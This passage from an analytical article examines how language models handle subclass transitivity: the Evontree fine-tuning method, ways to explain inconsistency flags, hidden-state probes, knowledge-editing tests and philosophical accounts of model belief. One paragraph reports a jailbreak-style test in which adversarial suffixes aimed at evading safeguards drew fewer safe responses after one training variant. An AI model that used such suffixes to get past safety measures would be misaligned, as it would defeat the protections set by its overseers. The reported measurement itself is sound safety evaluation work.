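Evontree also changes the model, but without trying to identify the faulty statement. Tu and colleagues trust the premises that pass their triangle filter and train the model on every unconfirmed conclusion. This is reasonable when the model's answers about a conclusion are merely uncertain, since they then give no evidence against it. But they also keep the premises and train on the conclusion when the model's answers firmly deny it. About a quarter of the gap conclusions were probably false, so some of the training material was too.

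Tu and colleagues compared three ways of teaching the model these conclusions:

- The explicit variant turns each chain of reasoning directly into questions and answers.
- The implicit variant asks the model broader questions about the concepts in the chain, such as what the main functions of a skeletal muscle fibre are. The prompt includes the chain as a hint (skeletal muscle fibres are myocytes, and myocytes are cells), with permission to ignore it. The model is then fine-tuned on its own answers.
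- The mixed variant uses both kinds of material.

The hint is meant to lead to better answers, and training on those answers is meant to make the improvement permanent. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on three sets of medical questions, including results for versions of the implicit variant that each leave out one component.

| Version | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
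| Original model | 51.7% | 51.7% | 70.3% | 57.9% |
| Explicit | 43.4% | 48.6% | 76.4% | 56.1% |
| Implicit | 52.7% | 54.4% | 72.9% | 60.0% |
| Mixed | 51.0% | 57.4% | 74.7% | 61.0% |
| Implicit, without the triangle filter | 52.4% | 54.7% | 72.3% | 59.8% |
| Implicit, without selecting gaps | 52.6% | 54.1% | 72.5% | 59.7% |
| Implicit, without "ontology injecting" | 51.1% | 53.9% | 73.1% | 59.4% |

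The mixed variant did best, with a gain of 3.1 points, while the explicit variant made the model worse on average. For Med42-v2, the medical version of Llama, the implicit variant raised the average from 63.5% to 67.2% and the mixed variant slightly lowered it, in a comparison where the models also had supervised training for the question sets. Tu and colleagues reported the best of three variants for each model, which makes the method look somewhat better than if they had chosen one variant in advance.

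The last three rows suggest that the ontology contributed little. Tu and colleagues don't define the version without "ontology injecting", but it most likely leaves the chains out of the prompts. This version still scored 59.4%, so 1.5 points of the implicit variant's 2.1-point gain didn't depend on the chains. Training the model on its own answers to medical questions may have improved how it responds to such questions without teaching it anything about subclasses. The mixed variant had no such comparison, so it is unclear how much of its larger gain came from the ontology.

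Selecting the gaps, the part that uses the consistency check, added only 0.3 points. The triangle filter added 0.2 points, even though far more of the gap conclusions were false without it. If the model had been learning these conclusions and using them to answer the questions, so many extra false ones would probably have done more harm. All of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, and Tu and colleagues report no error bars or repeated training runs to rule that out.

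Tu and colleagues also tested how often the models responded safely to harmful requests with a suffix designed to get around their safeguards. For Llama 3 8B, the share of safe responses fell from 96% to 84% after explicit training, while the implicit and mixed variants left it almost unchanged. The researchers suspect that the rigid question-and-answer format caused the drop.

Tu and colleagues don't report whether the training made either model more consistent. The medical questions don't measure this, because a model can answer more of them correctly and still fail to confirm that skeletal muscle fibres are cells. A direct test would run the acceptance test on the gap conclusions and their premises before and after training. It would also need chains not used in training, to show whether the model had become more consistent in general or had just learned particular conclusions. Like any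 acceptance test, it should include some false statements.

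## What a flag shows about knowledge inside the model

Training a model on its gap conclusions, as Evontree does, makes most sense if the model lacks those facts. But a gap can have other causes. Suppose a model accepts that skeletal muscle fibres are muscle cells and that muscle cells are cells, but won't confirm that skeletal muscle fibres are cells. If no word has changed its sense, there are at least four possible explanations:

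- Missing fact: the model never learned that skeletal muscle fibres are cells, and knows too little about them to work it out. It may have accepted that they are muscle cells only because both names contain "muscle".
- Failed recall: the model has stored the fact, but the question doesn't bring it out.
- Uncombined premises: the model has stored both premises, but not the conclusion, and doesn't put the premises together when it answers.
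- No settled view: the model's answers about all three statements depend on the wording, and the premises happened to come out as "yes".

The explanations predict different results on four tests. One test uses a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes while processing text).

| Explanation | Rewording | Step-by-step reasoning | Premises in the prompt | Probe |
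|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The conclusion stays unconfirmed, and a premise may fail too | Helps little | Help, because the model can now derive the conclusion | No sign of the conclusion |
| Failed recall | Some wordings or contexts bring the fact out | Often helps | Help, but so may a passage on the same topic | Finds the conclusion even when the answer is wrong |
| Uncombined premises | The conclusion stays unconfirmed, and the premises stay accepted | Helps once the model has written out both premises | Help, but a passage on the same topic doesn't | Finds the premises but not the conclusion |
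| No settled view | Answers change, including those about the premises | Different attempts reach different conclusions | The model goes along with them, even if they are false | Readings change with the wording |

Putting the premises in the prompt should help in almost every case, so the test needs two controls. One is a passage about muscle that contains neither premise. The other is a false premise, such as "muscle cells are minerals", followed by a question about what is actually true. The earlier test on medical specialists had neither control.

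A long list of flags probably contains all four kinds. No published study seems to have run all four tests on the same flags, so the evidence comes from studies of related questions.

### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate missing facts from failed recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and tested 13 models with two criteria:

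1. A model has stored a fact if it can supply the answer when the prompt contains the original passage up to that point.
2. A model knows a fact if it can answer four questions without the passage: two wordings that ask for the club and two that ask for the band.

The model attempted each question eight times and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. One success with the passage was enough for a fact to count as stored, but the model had to pass all four questions for the fact to count as known. Evontree's acceptance test also requires a pass on every wording, so a stored fact can fail it.

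The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they couldn't directly recall 26% to 34% of them. They couldn't recall 11% to 12% even when they reasoned before answering. Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share of facts stored fell from 99.5% for the most visited fifth of pages to 94.5% for the least visited fifth, while the share of stored facts it could recall fell from 84.6% to 63.3%.

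In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those they hadn't stored. If half the gaps a checker found were missing facts and half were failures to recall stored ones, and reasoning recovered 10% of the missing facts and 50% of the stored ones, then five in six of the recovered conclusions would already have been stored.

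For subclass statements, though, this test can't tell whether a model failed to recall the conclusion or had never combined the premises. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that need no derivation, so reasoning probably helped their models recall the answer rather than infer it. But a model that reasons about skeletal muscle fibres can write down that they are muscle cells, add that muscle cells are cells, and infer for the first time that the fibres are cells.

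Their result on rewording is more surprising. In 104 comparisons between questions that stayed close to the original text and more natural versions, they found no significant difference. Wording could still matter for individual facts, because the tests compared the overall distribution of scores. If some facts failed only in one wording and a similar number failed only in the other, the differences could cancel out. Still, the result suggests that a paraphrase is a weak way to bring out a stored fact, and that a checker would do better to restore the context. For the muscle example, it could give the model the opening of an encyclopaedia article on skeletal muscle fibres, cut off before the word "cell", and see how the model continues.

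Failed recall is probably less common in a subclass check than in these results. To answer the questions about Oasis, the model has to produce a name, but a subclass check needs only a yes or no, and models often affirm statements that they wouldn't generate. Calderon and colleagues found something similar when they asked about facts in reverse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse, and almost all the other models showed a similar drop. On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any model and was easier for nine of the 13.

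### GPT-4.1's missing spouses

This difference between producing and recognising an answer matters for the reverse spouse statements missing from GPTKB v1.5. GPT-4.1 could supply only 9% of them, returned nothing for 13%, and gave wrong names for the other 78%. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the model can't judge whether a relation is symmetric.

A flag doesn't establish that the model doesn't know the rule. Suppose GPT-4.1 has stated that Anna's spouse is Ben, but fails to name Anna when asked for Ben's spouse. If the second prompt doesn't include the first statement, the model has to recall Anna's name, and it can fail even if it would agree that marriage is symmetric. Calderon and colleagues found that some models, including GPT-4.1, were worse at recalling facts in reverse but no worse at recognising them.

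There are other reasons why the rate could be so low:

- The 100 cases were all ones in which the crawl had already failed to produce the reverse statement, so they were probably harder than average.
- Ben may be much less famous than Anna, and models find obscure facts harder to recall.
- The original statement may be wrong, as many in the knowledge base are. If Anna isn't married to Ben, there is no correct reverse statement to recall.
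- The names may refer to different things. The character Alexander Hamilton in the musical *Hamilton* has Eliza Hamilton as his spouse, but the crawl then describes her as a historical person.

Failed recall explains why right answers are missing, but not why GPT-4.1 gave a wrong name six times as often as it gave none. The model may lack some of the reverse facts and guess instead. Because the sample is small, the true success rate on such cases could be anywhere from about 5% to 16%, but even 16% is low.

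A better test of symmetry is to ask the model whether Anna is married to Ben and whether Ben is married to Anna. If it says yes to both, the problem was recall. If it says yes to one and no to the other, it has contradicted itself. Asking the same kind of question with invented names (if Dov is Mira's spouse, is Mira Dov's spouse?) would show whether the model can apply symmetry when it has nothing to recall.

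Correct reverse answers don't prove that a model has learned which relations are symmetric. In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020), BERT learned a set of symmetric facts and could then reverse new ones. But it also reversed every other relation, in close to 100% of cases, because its training had included no relation that runs only one way. A modern model has seen plenty of one-way relations, but a checker that prompts it to reverse "muscle cell is a synonym of myocyte" should still prompt it to reverse "muscle cells are cells" as well. The model should accept the first reversal and deny the second.

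### Probing the hidden states

Questions can only reveal what a model outputs. A probe might detect that a model represents the relation between skeletal muscle fibres and cells even when its answer is wrong.

An early study by Lin and Ng (2022) tested transitivity this way, using about 4,000 word pairs and their hidden states from BERT. According to Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, when the probe classified both premises of a chain correctly, it also classified the conclusion correctly about 80% of the time, which is a violation rate of about 20%. But the probe had trained on both direct pairs, such as robin and bird, and indirect ones, such as robin and animal, so it could have learned to recognise indirect pairs from its training examples.

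A probe can also learn facts about particular words. In a 2020 study that Cao and colleagues discuss, a probe for the superclass relation was right more than 90% of the time when it had seen the more specific word during training, but less than 60% of the time when both words were new. Since the probe was choosing between two answers, the second result is close to chance.

Both newer studies keep the training and test words separate. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, took 1,000 word pairs for each of five semantic relations from WordNet and put each pair into neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together". They trained a linear probe on each layer of three models to identify the relation. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

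| Relation (example) | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym (happy, joyful) | 46% | 50% | 72% | 74% |
| Second word more general (dog, animal) | 50% | 52% | 66% | 75% |
| Second word more specific (dog, beagle) | 55% | 59% | 80% | 84% |
| Antonym (happy, sad) | 65% | 68% | 91% | 98% |
| Unrelated (dog, table) | 49% | 62% | 86% | 93% |

The figures are averages over all layers, except in the last column. The hidden states clearly contain information about both relations that a checker uses, and the larger model's hidden states contain more of it. Diera and Scherp call synonymy the hardest relation, although Llama's average was lower on pairs whose second word is more general.

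Diera and Scherp also edited the hidden states to find out which components carry each relation. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many simpler features. In Llama, adding a relation's main features to unrelated pairs reliably shifted the probe towards that relation. Removing the features for "more specific" easily disrupted the probe's reading, but removing those for "more general" did not, apparently because that signal exists in several places at once. They measured only the effect on the probe, and didn't test whether Llama uses the same features when it answers a question about dogs and animals.

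Cao and colleagues designed a much stricter test. They took the two words from different sentences, so the model never processed the pair together, and trained the probe only on direct pairs. For a word w and a second word v with hidden states e_w and e_v, the probe gives each relation r the score

$$z_r = e_w^{\top} W_r\, e_v$$

where W_r is a table of numbers that the probe learns for that relation. It predicts the relation with the highest score. The results below are F1 scores after subtracting those of a probe trained on random numbers, except for the rows about order, which use the share of pairs that the probe got right both ways round. Zero therefore means no better than the random version. fastText is an older method that gives each word the same numbers in every sentence.

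| Test | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct superclass pairs | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Synonym pairs | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Superclass pairs, correct in both orders | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Synonym pairs, correct in both orders | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Indirect superclass pairs | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The last row averages over pairs that are two to nine links apart in WordNet. Llama's score fell with distance, from above 0.10 at two to six links to below zero at nine. This is roughly what we would expect if the model held the premises without combining them, since the direct links are easier to find than the conclusions that follow from them. But the direct links were hard to find too, and Cao and colleagues didn't restrict the test to chains in which the probe had both premises right, so their scores aren't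 violation rates.

The two studies used the same Llama model and reached very different results. One possible reason is that Llama works out the relation between two words when it reads them together, but doesn't store much of it in the hidden state of either word. If so, the model might not represent "skeletal muscle fibres are cells" anywhere until somebody asks about it. But the studies differ in other ways too. Diera and Scherp used equal numbers of each kind of pair and found the strongest signals in the middle layers, while Cao and colleagues had far more unrelated pairs and took their main results from the final layer. A low score could also mean that the model stores the relation in a form this kind of probe can't read.

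Explaining a flag would require a different experiment, in which researchers train a probe to distinguish true subclass statements from false ones and then apply it to the conclusions the model fails to confirm. If the probe classified most of these conclusions as true, failed recall would be the more likely explanation.

Such a probe would have to handle negated statements, which earlier probes didn't. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) tested a probe that had seemed to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. It was right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even with some negated sentences in its training data. The probe had evidently learned to detect something that only coincided with truth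 in the original data, so it would have been useless for deciding whether a model really rejects the claim that skeletal muscle fibres are cells.

### Changing a fact and testing its consequences

Knowledge editing offers more direct evidence about whether models combine premises. It changes a model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to one question. If the model derives related answers from the edited fact, those answers should change too.

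Cohen and colleagues (2023) built a test of this called RippleEdits. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of an edit that replaces the sibling of the musician Prince. Afterwards, the model should give the new name when asked for the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name, or the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, which Prince founded. The first question resembles synonym propagation, and the second requires the model to combine two facts, as transitivity does.

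*SUIT* (2025) reports the accuracy of three editing methods on 100 edits about well-known entities:

| What the question tests | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new fact under another name for the subject | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Logical by-products of the new fact | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Facts about the new sibling, such as a profession | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| The new fact through a description of the subject, such as the founder of a label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
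| Unrelated facts about the subject, which should stay the same | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |

With the two better methods, the change always reached the aliases but never the descriptions. This fits the idea that a model treats "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" as the same person but stores the founding of the label as a separate fact and doesn't combine it with the new one.

The perfect score on aliases may be misleading, however. The right answer to an alias question is the new name, so a model that produced this name for almost any question about Prince would also score 100%. The low scores on unrelated facts suggest that the edits spread too far. *PropMEND* (2025) found that 31.9% of the RippleEdits questions about consequences have an answer that appears word for word in the edit, so a model can get them right by copying.

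The failures are also hard to interpret. MEMIT reached 13.1% of the aliases and AlphaEdit all of them, so the result depends heavily on the editing method. Editing is also an unusual way for a model to learn, and a model trained on thousands of documents about Prince's family may connect the facts much better than one edited to change a single answer.

Some newer methods don't rely on the model to infer the consequences of an edit. In an example from *ChainEdit* (2025), an edit changes Alice's father to Carol, but the model still outputs Rose as her mother. ChainEdit applies the rule that a person's mother is the father's spouse, queries the model for Carol's spouse, gets Mary, and edits Alice's father and mother together. This rule fails for many real families, so it can introduce errors, but subclass transitivity has no such exceptions if every subclass statement means "every A is a B".

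*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) also lists the facts that must not change. If an edit replaces the president of the United States, the First Lady should change too, but the capital, currency, language and continent should stay the same. The method uses logical rules to derive the facts that should change, and during the edit it protects those that should not.

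RippleEdits doesn't test subclass hierarchies, but its approach would suit them well. Researchers could edit a model to accept the false statement that muscle cells are a kind of mineral, then ask three questions:

1. Are myocytes minerals? A yes would show that the change had reached a synonym.
2. Are skeletal muscle fibres minerals? A yes would show that it had reached a subclass.
3. Are neurons minerals? A yes would show that the edit had spread too far.

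Because the edited fact is false, the model is very unlikely to have learned these conclusions during training. If it answers yes to the second question and no to the third, it has probably combined the edited premise with one it already had. Unlike step-by-step reasoning, this test would distinguish combining premises from recalling a stored conclusion.

### Whether accepted statements count as beliefs

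A flag seems to show that a model holds conflicting beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether that description makes sense, because some think conflicting answers are a reason not to call them beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein make coherence one of four requirements for a representation in a model to count as a belief. To be coherent, the representation should be logically consistent, or nearly so, and stay the same when a statement is reworded. The other requirements are that it should be accurate on questions the model ought to be able to answer, work the same way across subjects, and affect the model's output. They cite the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, for whom coherence is a precondition for having any beliefs. On that view, a model that contradicts itself about muscle fibres may have no definite belief about them.

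By contrast, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) points out that people contradict themselves too. Their beliefs are often fuzzy, and their answers can depend on how they are asked. Hampton's students broke transitivity with car seats, chairs and furniture, but we wouldn't conclude that they had no beliefs about chairs. The paper discusses a view that Goldstein and Lederman (2025) call interpretationism, which says that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. The paper doesn't endorse this view, but it asks whether beliefs are useful for predicting what models do. It finds that the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of their beliefs, especially for the most capable models.

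The two sides disagree less than they first seem to, because Herrmann and Levinstein also accept that people aren't perfectly coherent and treat all four requirements as matters of degree. A few flags among thousands of chains would therefore count only slightly against a model having beliefs, but widespread contradictions about one subject would be a good reason to doubt that it has beliefs about that subject.

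Treating belief as a matter of degree also changes what a gap means. Let a and b be the probabilities that a model gives to the two premises and c the probability that it gives to the conclusion. The rules of probability require only that

$$c \ge a + b - 1$$

Suppose a checker accepts every statement with a probability above 0.7, and a model gives the two premises 0.75 and 0.80 and the conclusion 0.60. The checker reports a gap because it accepts both premises but not the conclusion. The probabilities are still coherent, since the conclusion only needs to be at least 0.55, the sum of the premises' probabilities minus 1. The gap comes from turning three uncertain judgements into yes or no. If the premises had 0.95 each, the conclusion would need at least 0.90, so 0.60 would be incoherent. A checker with reliable probabilities could use this lower bound to decide which gaps are worth explaining.

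Other accounts of belief require less. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) follows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who suggests that a model believes something if it consistently gives that answer, or a similar one, when asked directly. On this account, a model can believe both premises without believing the conclusion, and a gap is a conclusion it has failed to draw. It could also believe the conclusion's denial, and then its beliefs would contradict each other.

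*Are language models rational?* (2024) questions whether the standard applies to language models. It grants that a model's internal states represent things, but argues that a representation is a belief only if it is supposed to be true, so that being false makes it defective. If a model's states aren't supposed to be true in this sense, a model that accepts the premises and denies the conclusion isn't irrational, although at least one of its three answers is still false.

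A checker can make some progress without settling the philosophy, because how a model uses a belief matters under both interpretationism and Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements. If a model denies that skeletal muscle fibres are cells, the checker can ask whether they have a cell membrane, whether they contain nuclei, and whether a drug that enters every human cell would enter them. If the model consistently answers as if muscle fibres were cells, its denial does not predict the rest of its behaviour well, and failed recall or an odd response to the original question becomes a more likely explanation. If its answers to these questions also conflict, it probably has no settled view.
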